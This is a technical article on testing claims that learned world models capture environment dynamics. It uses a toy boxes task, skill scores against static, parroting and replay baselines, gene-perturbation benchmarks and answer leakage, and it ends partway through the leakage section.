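# How to test claims that a learned model captures the dynamics of its environment

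## What it means for a learned model to capture how an environment changes

A learned model of an environment is a program, usually a neural network, that researchers fit to records of how some part of the world behaves. The records may come from board games, robot arms, weather stations or written stories. The dynamics of the environment are the rule that gives its next state, or the probabilities of its possible next states, from the current state and the action someone takes. Researchers in several fields claim that their network has learned this rule, and not just which outputs are common. Many of them call such a network a "world model", a term that lacks a precise definition, as Zhang, Chen and Chen (2025) note in *When do Neural Networks Learn World Models?*. According to *World Models* (2026), a broad survey of the field, confusion over the term affects how researchers evaluate their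 systems, so a video generator can be called a world model because its footage scores well, even if it cannot take an action as input.

### A world of boxes

A very small environment is enough to fix the vocabulary. It has three numbered boxes and four objects: an apple, a key, a coin and a watch. The operation "put" brings an object from outside into a box, "remove" takes an object out of a box and leaves it outside, and "move" shifts an object from one box to another. An instruction that does not fit the situation, such as removing the coin from a box that does not hold it, changes nothing. Everything reaches the model as text:

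*The apple is in Box 1, the key and the coin are in Box 2, Box 3 is empty. Move the apple from Box 1 to Box 3. Box 3 contains the*

The correct continuation is "apple". This is a smaller version of the seven-box task that Kim and Schuster (2023) introduced in *Entity Tracking in Language Models*.

The state is the set of facts about the environment that, together with the upcoming actions, is enough to predict what happens next. Here, the state is the location of each object. Each of the four objects can be in one of three boxes or outside, which gives 4⁴ = 256 states. The order in which the key and the coin entered Box 2 is not part of the state, because it doesn't affect anything that can happen later. An action is one instruction. Each object has three put, three remove and six move instructions, which gives 48 possible actions.

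An observation is whatever reaches the model, and it may show less than the state. For example, "Box 2 contains the key and the coin" doesn't give the apple's location, which a reader has to find in the earlier text. Formal treatments therefore model states and observations separately. *Agentic World Modeling* (Chu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) uses one function for how the hidden state changes and another for how it produces observations. *An Introduction to World Models for Generalist Agents* (2026) uses the same partially observed decision process as its general formulation.

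The transition function, P(s'|s,a), is the probability that the next state is s' if the current state is s and the action is a. In the boxes world, each state and action can lead to only one next state, so a table with 256 × 48 = 12,288 rows would describe all the dynamics. In a world where one move in ten ends with the object dropped outside, P is 0.9 for the intended result of a move and 0.1 for the object lying outside.

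A policy is the rule by which an agent chooses actions. Someone who tidies everything into Box 3 and someone who picks instructions at random will produce very different texts, even though the transition function is the same for both. The policy also determines which situations appear in the data, so if nobody ever removes the watch, the data contain no example of what removing it does.

In a rollout, the model predicts several steps ahead, basing each later prediction on its previous one, so mistakes carry over. If its errors are independent, a model that gets 95% of single steps right will get a ten-step rollout entirely right only about 60% of the time (0.95¹⁰ ≈ 0.60). A template is the fixed wording or format in which the text presents states, actions and questions, such as "Move the … from Box … to Box …", and is not part of the environment itself.

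### Four claims of rising strength

"The model has learned the dynamics" can mean any of the following.

1. The encoding claim: the model's internal activations contain the current state.
2. The prediction claim: the model predicts the next state correctly in situations like those in its data.
3. The action claim: it also predicts the effects of actions that it did not see anyone choose in those situations.
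4. The transfer claim: its predictions hold across wordings, combinations of objects and operations, and policies.

Each claim promises more than the one above it, and each can be true while the next is false.

A network trained only on static descriptions of boxes can encode where every object is without capturing how actions change those locations. A probe, which is a small predictor trained to read some property of the environment from a network's activations, may find the location of every object. But if the sentence "Move the apple from Box 1 to Box 3" is added to the description, the network can still complete "Box 1 contains the" with "apple", because nothing in its training depended on what "move" does. This is common with camera input, since an image already shows where things are.

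However, the order is not a chain of logical implication. In *Do Language Models Track Entities Across State Changes?*, Tang, Zhao and colleagues (2026) trained probes on the language model CodeLlama-13B at the point where it is about to name the contents of a box. Probes for whether an object was in that box reached nearly 90% accuracy (chance was about 50%). Probes for which of the seven boxes held each object mentioned in the text stayed below 30% (chance was about 12%). The model seems to gather the information it needs about one box when asked about it, rather than keep track of all seven throughout. It can therefore answer correctly about a box after several operations, even though these probes could not find a full state.

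The gap between the prediction claim and the action claim comes from the policy. Suppose that in every training text someone moves the apple one box onward: from 1 to 2, from 2 to 3, from 3 back to 1. A model that ignores the instruction and always shifts the apple one box onward is right every time. Told to remove the apple from Box 1, it still predicts that the apple will be in Box 2. What this model has learned is

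P(s'|s) = Σₐ π(a|s) · P(s'|s,a),

where π(a|s) is the probability that the policy chooses action a in state s. It has averaged over the policy's habits. If the person moves the apple onward 19 times in 20 and backward once, the same model scores 95%, and every one of its errors falls on the rarer action. Yu, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *How Should World Models Be Evaluated for Embodied Decision-Making?*, draw this line between observational prediction (what is likely to follow this history) and interventional prediction (what would follow if someone outside the system set the action), and they hold that decisions need the interventional kind.

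The gap also appears in simulated robots. In *Does Your World Model Know Actions Have Consequences?*, Gaggar, Berry and Murphey (2026) retrained only the part of a released control system that predicts the next internal state, using 100,000 interactions each time. One version learned from expert demonstrations alone, and another from demonstrations with random noise added to the actions. The two had similar errors in predicted state. The researchers then changed the action slightly and compared the predicted change in outcome, Δ̂, with the true change, Δ, using the measure ‖Δ̂ − Δ‖ / ‖Δ‖. This measure is 0 for a perfect model and 1 for a model that predicts no effect. The version trained with noise was about 16% more accurate at predicting these changes when pushing a cube and about 48% more accurate when inserting a peg. The evidence is limited to two tasks in a short workshop paper, but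 the result is expected because the expert demonstrations alone contained little information about what other actions would have done.

The boxes task provides an example of the gap between the action claim and the transfer claim. Tang and colleagues found that language models carry out "remove" by marking the object, wherever it is, as something not to name. Erasing that mark at the object's name brought the object back into the answer, while erasing the corresponding signal at the box number did not. This shortcut causes no errors on the standard test items, because each object is in only one box. But if the key is in Box 2 and the text reads "Remove the key from Box 1", nothing should change, yet a model with the shortcut leaves the key out when it lists the contents of Box 2. Tang and colleagues wrote 300 items for each of three such situations and counted how often models wrongly omitted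 the object.

| Situation | CodeLlama-13B | Llama-3.1-70B |
|---|---|---|
| The text removes an object from a box that does not hold it | 84% | 49% |
| Two boxes hold the same kind of object, and the text removes one | 56% | 27% |
| The text removes an object and then puts it back | 62% | 1% |

The failure is not uniform, since the larger model nearly always handled the returned object. Both models are well behind current ones, so the percentages are better evidence that this kind of failure occurs than of how often it occurs today. A change in wording or policy can undermine the transfer claim in the same way. A model may handle "remove the coin from Box 2" but not "take the coin out of Box 2", or may fail when a box is fuller than any box was in training.

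### Definitions with and without actions

The most careful definition of a world model inside a network stays close to the encoding claim. Li, Viégas and Wattenberg (2025), in *What Does it Mean for a Neural Network to Learn a "World Model"?*, start from a world W, an observation function α that turns the world into input data, and a network that they cut in two: its early part f₁ turns the input into internal activations Z, and its later part f₂ turns Z into the output. The activations contain a world model M if there are two functions, φ from the world to M and g from the activations to M, such that

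φ = g ∘ f₁ ∘ α.

There are two routes from the world to M, and they must give the same result. In the boxes world, the first route uses φ to map the contents of the boxes to a record of where everything is. The second produces the text, runs the network halfway and applies g to the activations. Both φ and g must come from classes of simple functions fixed in advance, and g is usually a linear map. Without that restriction, g could compute the state itself, and every network that preserved the necessary information would qualify. In practice, the two results need only be approximately equal.

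The paper adds three conditions to exclude the trivial cases that remain. A world model is "learned" only if no equally simple function could read M from the input. If every text ended with an up-to-date list of the boxes' contents in a fixed format, finding those contents inside the network would show little. A world model is "emergent" only if no simple function recovers M from the output, which rules out a network trained to print the contents of all the boxes. It is "causal" if M determines some aspect of what the network produces. The paper's example is a single neuron in a network trained on product reviews. The network wrote favourable text when researchers held the neuron at one value and unfavourable text when they held it at another.

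Li and colleagues explicitly do not require a model to simulate the results of actions, which they leave to future work. This omission matters less than it seems for text. After a series of operations, a simple function of the words is unlikely to give the contents of the boxes, so a network that meets the "learned" condition must have worked out the consequences of the operations it read, by the true rule or by some shortcut. The omission matters a great deal for a robot that sees its surroundings. Li and colleagues also allow for "local" world models that hold only for some states of the world, and they expect nothing more of general-purpose systems, so their definition does not cover the transfer claim either. Zhang and colleagues also leave out actions. In their sense, a representation learns the world model if it recovers the hidden variables that generated the data, up to a simple transformation.

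Definitions from reinforcement learning, the study of agents that learn from rewards, centre on actions. *General agents contain world models* (Richens, Abel and colleagues, 2025) defines a world model as any approximation P̂ of the transition function with bounded error, |P̂(s'|s,a) − P(s'|s,a)| ≤ ε, and distinguishes this from the use of the term for representations of the state alone. In the clumsy boxes world, with ε = 0.05, a model qualifies only if it gives every possible move a chance of success between 0.85 and 0.95, including moves that nobody ever makes. Chu and colleagues require a simulator's rollouts to stay coherent, respect the laws of the domain and respond sensibly to a change of action, and they point out that a rollout can be coherent and still ignore the action.

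Others fall in between. *A Definition and Roadmap for World Models* (2026) defines a world model as an approximation to the state transitions of the physical world, but treats prediction as secondary to understanding the present situation. Yu and colleagues accept both a narrow reading, which includes actions, and a broad one, which covers any model that predicts or generates future states. They object to "claim/evidence mismatch", where evidence for the broad reading is taken as support for the narrow one. That seems the right thing to object to. Meeting the 2025 definition justifies the encoding claim and something more, but saying that a network has learned the dynamics is a statement about states and actions together, so it requires at least the action claim.

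### Accuracy and weakening conditions

A predictor with no account of the environment can still be accurate, so high prediction accuracy does not settle which of these claims is true. Vafa, Chen and colleagues (2024) give an extreme case in *Evaluating the World Model Implicit in a Generative Model*. Two players drop discs into a grid of seven columns until it is full, and a move is legal unless its column is full. A guesser that always gives each column a probability of one seventh contains no information about the board, yet if the grid has 1,000 rows, it predicts a legal move in more than 99% of states. Vafa and colleagues prove that predicting the legal next moves exactly in every state would amount to recovering the rules, but nearly exact prediction does not guarantee this. The boxes task has a similar weakness. If one object leaves one of seven boxes, copying the opening description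 is still correct for the other six, which is why *Code Pretraining Improves Entity Tracking Abilities of Language Models* (2024) breaks its results down by how many operations touched the box. More data of the same kind may not help. Zhang and colleagues stress that functions built in different ways can fit the observed data equally well, and task performance cannot distinguish between them.

Behaviour can prove more than this if the task is demanding enough. Richens and colleagues consider agents that pursue sequences of up to n sub-goals and fail at most a fraction δ more often than the best possible agent. They prove that the agent's choices then determine an estimate of the transition function with an error of at most

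√( 2P(1 − P) / ((n − 1)(1 − δ)) ).

For a move that succeeds with probability 0.9 and an agent with δ = 0.1, the bound is about 0.45 at n = 2, which is nearly useless, and about 0.06 at n = 51. Richens and colleagues also prove that agents optimal only for immediate outcomes need not have learned anything about the transition function. The objection to accuracy therefore doesn't apply to all behavioural evidence. But the theorem behind the bound assumes a finite, fully observed environment and a guaranteed level of success, which a benchmark average does not provide.

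A claim therefore needs a weakening condition, which is a result, named before the test, that would lower confidence in the claim. For the prediction claim in the boxes world, the condition might be that the model does no better than a copy of the opening description on boxes that at least one operation has touched. The result must be less likely if the claim is true than if it is false, and how much less likely determines how far confidence should fall. Suppose someone gives the claim even odds and thinks the bad result has a 10% chance if the claim is true and a 60% chance if it is false. After seeing that result, their confidence in the claim should fall to 1/7, or about 14%. Such a result weakens the claim rather than refutes it because models also fail for other reasons. In the code-pretraining study, smaller models often broke the required answer format or left out some of the boxes,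 so a low score may partly reflect those errors.

It counts against the claim that a model captures how its environment changes if the model scores no better than a baseline that ignores change, if the evaluator's own intervention supplied the answer, or if performance fails under new wording, new combinations or new behaviour. These conditions are worth stating in advance, but there is no agreed standard list of them. Yu and colleagues sort evaluations into eight levels, from visual plausibility to usefulness for improving a policy, and argue that a single score for all uses is hard to defend. Chu and colleagues propose a minimal evaluation package. Both proposals mainly concern decision-making agents. Evaluators have to assemble the conditions from separate work on language models, latent world models for control, sequence models that play games, and scientific forecasting.

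## Baselines that do not model change

Copying the opening description of the boxes is a static baseline, a predictor that uses no account of change. Its score shows how well anyone could do on a test without knowing what any instruction does. Wang, Cheng and colleagues (2026) treat predicting change over time as the defining property of a world model in *World Models for Embodied Intelligence*, a survey of models for robots and vehicles. A model with that property should beat a static baseline, at least where something changes. But evaluators can choose from several baselines, and a model can beat one and lose to another.

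### What each baseline rules out

Each baseline stands for one way of scoring well without the dynamics.

| Baseline | Its prediction | The explanation it tests |
|---|---|---|
| No change, or persistence | The next state is the same as the present one | Most things stay as they are |
| Most frequent state | Each object is where it most often was in the training data | Some outcomes are common whatever happened before |
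| Long-run average | Every measured quantity takes its mean value | Guesses near the middle are rarely far off |
| Copying an earlier stretch | Whatever followed the most similar earlier moment follows again | The record repeats itself |
| Replaying recorded actions | The actions that worked last time work again | Every attempt starts from the same situation |
| Additive or linear model | The effects of separate actions add up | Actions rarely interfere with one another |

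In the boxes world, if the text starts with the apple in Box 1, the no-change baseline answers "Box 1". The most-frequent-state baseline ignores the text, so if the watch ended up in Box 3 in 60% of the training texts, it always answers "Box 3" for the watch. The long-run average is the equivalent baseline for temperatures, voltages and other measured quantities. The replay baseline, used for agents, tests whether success at a task is evidence that the agent has learned how its surroundings respond.

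An additive model predicts change, because it uses the measured effect of each action. A learned model that loses to it may still have learned those effects, but the loss weakens the claim that it has learned how they combine. A baseline that always predicts the average effect of all the actions in the data also predicts change, but it ignores which action was taken. Comparing the learned model with this baseline therefore bears on the claim that the model has learned the effects of actions, as does comparing it with a prediction of zero effect.

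### The skill score and the changed cases

The skill score puts the comparison with a baseline into one number, the share of the baseline's error that the model removes:

skill = 1 − (model error ÷ baseline error)

A perfect model scores 1, a model that only matches the baseline scores 0, and a worse one scores below 0.

Suppose an evaluator asks 100 questions about where an object is after a series of instructions, and in 80 of them the object is still where it started. The no-change baseline gets those 80 right and the other 20 wrong. A model answers 78 of the 80 unchanged questions and 7 of the 20 changed ones correctly, for a total of 85%. It makes 15 errors against the baseline's 20, so its skill is 1 − 15/20 = 0.25. But it is right only 35% of the time when the object has moved, which is hardly better than guessing. A moved object can be in any of three other places, so someone who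 knew only that it had moved would get about 6 or 7 of the 20 right by picking one of those places at random.

Very different models can have the same skill score against a no-change baseline, because the score subtracts the number of unchanged questions a model gets wrong (u) from the number of changed questions it gets right (c). The score is (c − u)/C, where C is the total number of changed questions. A model that gets 7 of 20 changed questions right and 2 unchanged questions wrong scores (7 − 2)/20 = 0.25.

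| Model | Unchanged questions right (of 80) | Changed questions right (of 20) | Accuracy | Skill |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The model above | 78 | 7 | 85% | 0.25 |
| One that seldom predicts a change | 80 | 5 | 85% | 0.25 |
| One that predicts too many changes | 65 | 20 | 85% | 0.25 |

Evaluators therefore have to score the changed cases separately, as Kim and Schuster did for their boxes. They also have to report the unchanged cases, since the model in the last row would otherwise look perfect. The changed cases need a different baseline, because predicting no change always scores zero on them and any correct guess beats it. If a publication gives only the total and the no-change score, readers can still use the formula to calculate the skill, and accuracy on the changed cases is at least that high.

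The choice of baseline also matters for numerical forecasts. Suppose a quantity fluctuates around a fixed mean with variance σ², and let ρ be the correlation between its present value and its value at the time being predicted. The no-change forecast has an expected squared error of 2σ²(1 − ρ), and the long-run average has an expected squared error of σ², so the no-change forecast is better when ρ is above 0.5. Far ahead, where ρ is close to 0, the no-change forecast has about twice the error of the average. A model that outputs only the average would then have a skill of about 0.5 against the no-change forecast, without having learned anything about how the quantity moves. A fair test compares the model with whichever baseline has the lowest expected error at that forecast distance.

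An early use of these baselines on language models shows how heavily results can depend on the unit of scoring. In *Implicit Representations of Meaning in Neural Language Models*, Li, Nye and Andreas (2021) trained probes on the language models BART and T5 to test whether their activations encoded the state of a situation after the text described changes to it. The Alchemy texts were instructions for draining, pouring and mixing coloured liquids in beakers, and the TextWorld texts came from text-based games in which a player opens containers and moves objects. In Alchemy, the probe read the activations at the words of the opening description, such as "the first beaker has 2 green". The initial state is the easiest information to find there, so the obvious rival explanation for a probe's success is that it recovers the initial state and none of the changes.

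| Test | Probe on T5 | No change | Most frequent state | Probe on an untrained network |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TextWorld, every fact about the state right | 53.8% | 9.7% | 1.8% | 11.3% |
| TextWorld, every fact about one entity right | 96.9% | 74.1% | 81.8% | 74.5% |
| Alchemy, every fact about the state right | 14.3% | 0% | 0% | 0.4% |
| Alchemy, every fact about one beaker right | 75.5% | 62.7% | 32.4% | 64.9% |

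People usually take the whole-state results from this work, in which the probe scores 53.8% against 9.7% for the no-change baseline in TextWorld, and 14.3% against 0% in Alchemy. A whole state counts as right only if every fact in it is right, so the no-change baseline fails if even one beaker has changed. Its score of zero in Alchemy is therefore little guide to how hard the task is. The scores for single beakers are more informative. The no-change baseline is right for 62.7% of them, so 37.3% had changed. The probe is wrong for 24.5%, which gives it a skill of 1 − 24.5/37.3, or about 0.34, so it must have been right about at least a third of the changed beakers. This supports the encoding claim, because it shows that T5's activations held more than the opening description, but it is a less striking result than the whole-state comparison. For single entities, predicting the most frequent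 state is a stronger baseline than no change in TextWorld and a much weaker one in Alchemy, so an evaluator who had used only one of the two would have set too low a standard on one of the datasets.

### Copying the past

The no-change baseline copies only the present state. A stronger baseline searches the whole input for a moment like the present one and copies what came next. Zhang and Gilpin (2025) built such a baseline in *Context Parroting* after noticing that Chronos, a large forecasting network, often predicted chaotic systems this way.

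1. Take the last D values of the input.
2. Compare them with every earlier stretch of D values and find the closest one, measured by Euclidean distance.
3. Copy everything from the end of that stretch to the end of the input, and repeat the copy until the forecast is long enough.

With D = 2 and the input 1, 4, 7, 3, 0, 5, 1.1, 3.9, the closest match to the last two values is the opening pair, 1 and 4. The procedure copies what followed that pair, without reference to equations, forces or causes, so the forecast is 7, 3, 0, 5, 1.1, 3.9, and then 7 again.

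Zhang and Gilpin compared parroting with six foundation models for time series, which are networks trained on large and varied collections of data to forecast new series without further training. The main test used 135 simulated chaotic systems from fields such as neuroscience, climate science and astrophysics. Each model was given 512 successive values of one variable and had to predict the next 300, which covered ten Lyapunov times. The Lyapunov time is the typical timescale on which small errors in a chaotic system grow exponentially. They repeated this for every variable and for 20 starting points per system. Parroting had a lower forecast error than all six models, and the overall distribution of its predicted values was closer to the true one. It also needed about a millionth of the computation that Chronos did.

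In a version of the test with 0.1% noise, the mean absolute error after one Lyapunov time was 0.233 for parroting and 0.297 for Chronos, with values scaled to a standard deviation of 1. The skill of Chronos against parroting was about −0.27. Three other models had errors between 0.377 and 0.491, partly because several of them drift quickly towards the mean and so resemble the long-run average. The parroting error varied widely, with a standard deviation of 0.221, nearly as large as its mean.

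Results are more mixed outside this collection of systems. The next table gives mean absolute errors 50 steps ahead on four larger systems, two simulated and two measured. Picking the best of six models separately for each task overstates how well the models perform.

| System | Parroting | Best foundation model | Its skill against parroting |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simulated turbulent flow | 0.403 | 0.382 (Moirai) | 0.05 |
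| Electrocardiograms | 0.624 | 0.684 (Moirai) | −0.10 |
| 28 coupled electronic circuits | 0.083 | 0.111 (Chronos) | −0.34 |
| 23 simulated coupled oscillators | 0.004 | 0.004 (Moirai) | 0.00 |

Two models did slightly better than parroting on the turbulent flow, and two did so on the electrocardiograms under squared error. But parroting was the only method in the top three for every task and measure.

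According to Zhang and Gilpin, a foundation model that can't beat parroting "arguably has failed to learn the underlying physics of the system". The qualification matters because their analysis shows that the one-step error of parroting falls in proportion to L^(−1/d), where L is the length of the input and d is the fractal dimension of the set of states that the system visits. If d is 2, an input four times as long halves the error. With a long enough input, parroting can reach any desired accuracy on a system of this kind, so failing to beat it on a very long input is weak evidence against a model. Short inputs are a better test because they contain no good match to copy, so a network that had learned the equations should be much more accurate than parroting.

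Chronos beats parroting on short inputs. Zhang and Gilpin suspect that it does so by continuing the local trend. If so, another baseline would be needed, a line through the last few points. They also point out that parroting assumes the system's statistics stay the same over time, so a slow drift in the data would put parroting at a disadvantage for reasons unrelated to physics.

Long-run statistics cannot distinguish a model that copies from one that has learned the dynamics any better than short-run errors can. Researchers who can't expect exact forecasts of a chaotic system often check whether a model reproduces these statistics, such as the strength of the system's fluctuations at each frequency. In the experiments, a parroted forecast matched these frequency patterns better than Chronos and DynaMix, the two strongest foundation models in that respect, even though it repeats in a cycle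 and a chaotic system never does. Zhang and Gilpin recommend tests that a model cannot pass by copying, such as inferring a parameter that does not appear directly in the data or forecasting in a regime that the input does not cover.

Copying works for actions as well as for observations. Computer-use agents are AI systems that operate software by looking at the screen, clicking and typing. Their success does not by itself show that they know how the software responds. *Computer Use at the Edge of the Statistical Precipice* (D'Oro, Silwal and colleagues, 2026) tests a script of about one megabyte on two established benchmarks, OSWorld and MobileWorld, and on the paper's own benchmark, DigiWorld. For each task, the script stores the clicks and keystrokes from one successful attempt by a frontier model and repeats them without ever looking at the screen.

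| Benchmark | Frontier model | Blind replay | Skill of the frontier model against replay |
|---|---|---|---|
| OSWorld | 70.6% | 71.1% | −0.02 |
| MobileWorld | 32.7% | 41.5% | −0.15 |
| DigiWorld | 45.7% | 6.9% | 0.42 |

Replay can beat the model whose actions it copies because it keeps that model's successful attempts. If the software is deterministic and always starts from the same state, a sequence of actions that worked once will work again. Suppose the frontier model solves a task with probability p and the researchers record k attempts. Replay fails only if all k attempts failed, so it succeeds with probability 1 − (1 − p)^k. For p = 0.3 and k = 5, that is about 0.83. Averaged over tasks, this is what researchers report as "pass@k", the chance that at least one of k attempts succeeds. D'Oro and colleagues prove that a pass@k score on a fixed benchmark is the expected score of a blind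 script, one that ignores what is on the screen.

Replay fails on DigiWorld because the starting situation varies, so recorded clicks land on the wrong buttons. The benchmark has 15 mobile apps and changes their data, visual theme and opening screen independently, which gives more than 3.2 million configurations.

These results don't show that the frontier model was replaying actions. It found the successful sequences while looking at the screen, and it did far better than the script on DigiWorld. The tie on OSWorld shows only that OSWorld scores can't distinguish an agent that anticipates what a click will do from one that has seen the right clicks before. The script's success also doesn't contradict the theorem of Richens and colleagues, which concerns agents that succeed at many different sequences of goals, whereas the script has one sequence of actions for each task and can't adapt it.

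### Gene perturbations and the meaning of a tie

The most thorough debate about what it means for a model to lose to a simple baseline comes from cell biology. Here, a cell's state is its gene expression, meaning how active each of its thousands of genes is, and the action is a perturbation, in which researchers use a genetic tool to turn one or two genes up or down. Several deep learning models are said to predict the resulting expression, including for perturbations nobody has tried. That would be a form of the action claim, and for untried pairs of genes it comes close to the transfer claim.

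In *Deep-learning-based gene perturbation effect prediction does not yet outperform simple linear baselines* (*Nature Methods*, 2025), Ahlmann-Eltze, Huber and Anders tested seven such models. Five were foundation models trained on data from very large numbers of single cells: scGPT, scFoundation, scBERT, Geneformer and UCE. The other two, GEARS and CPA, were deep learning models built to predict the effects of perturbations. scBERT, Geneformer and UCE were not designed for this task, so the researchers added a linear step that converted their outputs into gene expression.

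The first test concerned pairs. In an existing dataset, biologists had turned up 100 genes singly and 124 pairs of genes in a line of human leukaemia cells. The models trained on all the single perturbations and on half of the pairs and then predicted the other 62 pairs, with five different random splits. The additive baseline used only the single perturbations. If y∅ is the expression of an untouched cell, and yA and yB are the expression after perturbing gene A or gene B, it predicts

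yA + yB − y∅

for the pair, on a logarithmic scale. A gene with a level of 5 in untouched cells, 7 after perturbing A and 6 after perturbing B should be at 8 after both. Every model had a substantially larger error than this sum over the 1,000 most active genes, and the ranking held for other measures and other sets of genes.

An additive baseline can't predict interactions, which are cases where a pair's effect differs from what we would expect from the sum of the single effects. Ahlmann-Eltze and colleagues found 5,035 interactions among 124,000 combinations of a pair and a measured gene, and tested whether the models could identify them. None did better than a baseline that always predicts no change. Where the single effects are large, a prediction of no change is far from their sum, so it counts as predicting that the pair does less than expected. Most real interactions are of this kind,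 so the baseline scores well without modeling any change. The deep learning models seldom predicted the rarer interactions in which a pair does more than the sum, and were seldom right when they did.

In the second test, the models predicted the effects of perturbing single genes that had not been perturbed in the training data. The simplest baseline predicted the average expression over all the training perturbations, whichever gene was perturbed. Another was a linear model, Y ≈ GWPᵀ + b, in which b is that average, G describes each measured gene with ten numbers, P describes each perturbed gene in the same way, and W links the two. No deep learning model consistently beat either baseline. The linear model beat all the other methods when P was taken from a separate dataset of perturbation experiments. Pretraining on unperturbed cells helped only slightly, as the distinction between observational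 and interventional prediction would suggest.

Several researchers have replied that the scoring is at fault. In *Deep Learning-Based Genetic Perturbation Models Do Outperform Uninformative Baselines on Well-Calibrated Metrics* (2025), Miller and colleagues used 14 datasets to test whether each of 13 measures clearly separates a negative control (a prediction with no specific information) from a positive control (a stand-in for a very good prediction). Squared error and the correlation of changes relative to untouched cells often failed this test. On the measures that passed, most of which use weights or ranks, the deep learning models beat the no-change, average and linear baselines, and sometimes the additive baseline.

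Measurement noise can keep the skill score low even for a good model. Suppose the average baseline has an error of 10, and even the true response would have an error of 9 because the test measurements are noisy. No model can then have a skill above 0.1, and one that has learned half of what there is to learn scores 0.05. *AmbiModBench* (2026) includes a calibration test for this problem. It scores the mixture (1 − a)m + aq as a rises from 0 to 1, where m is the average response and q is a real repeat of the measurement for the perturbation in question. The mixture contains more specific information as a rises, so a measure that barely changes cannot detect partial knowledge. The test also shuffles the gene labels to catch measures that compare only the overall spread of expression values, since these give the same score when every change is attached to the wrong gene.

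A measure can also favour the baseline. In *Systema* (2025), simple averages of perturbed cells performed about as well as CPA, GEARS and scGPT on data from ten datasets. Perturbed cells tend to differ from untouched ones in a common way, regardless of which gene was altered. Using untouched cells as the reference therefore raises the score of the average baseline, and of any model that has learned only this shared response. One remedy is to check whether a predicted profile is closer to the real profile for that perturbation than to the profiles for others. A model that predicts the same profile for every perturbation can't do well on this test, which *Attribution-based diagnostics for single-cell foundation models* (2026) calls centroid accuracy.

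Huber and Ahlmann-Eltze, who made the original comparison, respond to the criticism in the slides for a talk, *Benchmarking perturbation predictions* (2025), by describing a weakness in each of the proposed measures. Centroid accuracy depends on how similar the perturbations in the test are. Scoring only the genes that respond most strongly focuses on the largest changes, but it removes all the negative examples, so a model isn't penalized for predicting changes that didn't occur. Reporting only the changed boxes is the same mistake, and weighting genes by their response can introduce a milder version of it.

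Even with a sensitive measure, a baseline may win because the effects are small. *Bias-variance analysis*, a supplement to a 2025 benchmark study in *Genome Biology*, works this out for a single gene. Let the true effect of a perturbation be β and the measurement noise have variance σ². A model with the right form has to estimate β from the data, and with n perturbed samples its estimate has variance σ²/n. Its expected squared error on a new perturbed sample is σ² + σ²/n, while a model that assumes no effect has an error of σ² + β². The model that assumes no effect wins whenever

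β² < σ²/n.

With σ = 1, n = 4 and β = 0.4, the error is 1.25 for the model with the right form and 1.16 for the baseline that assumes nothing happens. With 25 samples, the first model's error falls to 1.04, below the baseline's. The model does worse than the baseline with 4 samples because they are too few to estimate a weak effect precisely, although its rule is otherwise correct.

The mix of cases in the test set has a similar effect. *Where Simple Baselines Fail* (2026) measures, for each perturbation, how much of the achievable improvement a simple baseline already captures. Across nine datasets, baselines nearly solved about 40% of the cases and left about 30% largely unexplained. On the unexplained cases, GEARS, scGPT and a third model, PRESAGE, beat the baselines and recovered which genes respond and in which direction, though not by how much. The average over all cases hid these gains,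 just as a total of 85% hides what happens to 20 changed objects. The gains should be read with caution, because selecting cases where a baseline fails gives any other predictor an advantage. Baseline scores are no more stable than model scores when the mix of cases changes. In *Rethinking Perturbation Prediction Baselines*, Sun, Zhu and Chen predicted the most common outcome for each gene and were right 62% to 80% of the time on curated benchmarks, but this baseline's performance collapsed on the full, unfiltered data.

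A tie with a static baseline has at least three possible explanations: the model has not learned the dynamics, the measure does not detect what it has learned, or the test contains too little change for learning to show. One way to tell these apart, drawn from the gene studies, is to look at the predictions before scoring them. Ahlmann-Eltze and colleagues found that, for most genes, the predictions of scGPT, UCE and scBERT did not vary from one perturbation to another, which the choice of measure cannot explain. This finding may still be compatible with the more favourable results, since a prediction that shifts very slightly in the right direction can score well on rank-based measures and badly on squared error.

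The measure and the model are also less separate than the replies imply, because the same measure can be used to train the model. *Diversity by Design* (2025) links squared error to "mode collapse", in which a model gives nearly the same prediction for every perturbation, and reports that training with a weighted error improved the results. If that link holds, training on an insensitive measure can produce a model that has learned little about individual perturbations. Its tie with the baseline is then accurate, even though the measure is poor.

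Another way is to check how far predictions could improve on the baseline. In *The Delta Gap* (2026), the correlation between predicted and real changes was 0.267 for the training average and 0.076 for GEARS. A method that used the true answer to find the most similar perturbations in the training data reached 0.592. The same data therefore allowed better predictions, and the measure could detect the improvement, so it is harder to attribute the model's low score to the test. However, the comparison covers one dataset and mainly one deep learning model, and *Representation learning of single-cell RNA-seq data*, a review of the field, concludes that "the jury is still out" on the wider dispute.

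In the boxes world, the corresponding check takes almost no work. A short program that applies each instruction correctly gets every question right, so the evaluator can calculate in advance how far the true dynamics would outscore the no-change baseline. If 98 of 100 questions concern objects that never moved, the program scores two points higher than the baseline, and a model that ties has failed at most two questions that could have distinguished it from the baseline. If 60 of the 100 questions concern objects that moved, the program scores 60 points higher. A tie is then strong evidence against the prediction claim, provided the evaluator decided beforehand how small a difference counts as a tie.

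## When the evaluator's instructions or data give away the answer

A model can beat every static baseline without capturing any of the dynamics if its input contains the answer. Suppose the model must predict where an apple is after the instruction "Move the apple from Box 1 to Box 3". A rule that repeats the last box mentioned outputs "Box 3" without tracking where the apple was. The rule is wrong only when the instruction doesn't fit the situation, for instance when the apple was in Box 2, so nothing changes. If 95 of 100 test instructions fit, the rule makes 5 errors and the no-change baseline makes 95, so the rule has a skill of about 0.95.

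Leakage is information about the correct answer that reaches the model or the measurement by a route other than the dynamics under test. The model's input offers four main routes:

- An instruction or question names the answer, as in the example above.
- The training data include the test trajectories, or close relatives of them, so the model can recall what came next.
- The context includes observations from after the moment the model is supposed to predict.
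- A variable that the test treats as hidden leaves visible traces in the state, so the model doesn't have to infer it from experience.

An evaluator's probes and edits of internal activations can also supply answers, but they need different controls.

### A goal that names the relation

Wang, Wei and Ling (2026), in *Grounding Spatial Relations in a Compact World Model*, describe in detail a case of leakage through an instruction. Their test environment is a simulated tabletop with four coloured shapes. One is the target and another is a reference object. The target lies to the left of, to the right of, above or below the reference object, so guessing is right 25% of the time. An action pushes the target, and fixed rules determine where it ends up. Each episode also gives the agent a written goal, such as to move the target "to the left of" the reference object.

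The network encodes an image of the table, estimates the coordinates of the two objects, and predicts their coordinates after a push. In the problematic version, the predictor received the goal as well as the push. The researchers computed the relation from the predicted coordinates and compared it with the true one, finding an accuracy of 0.90.

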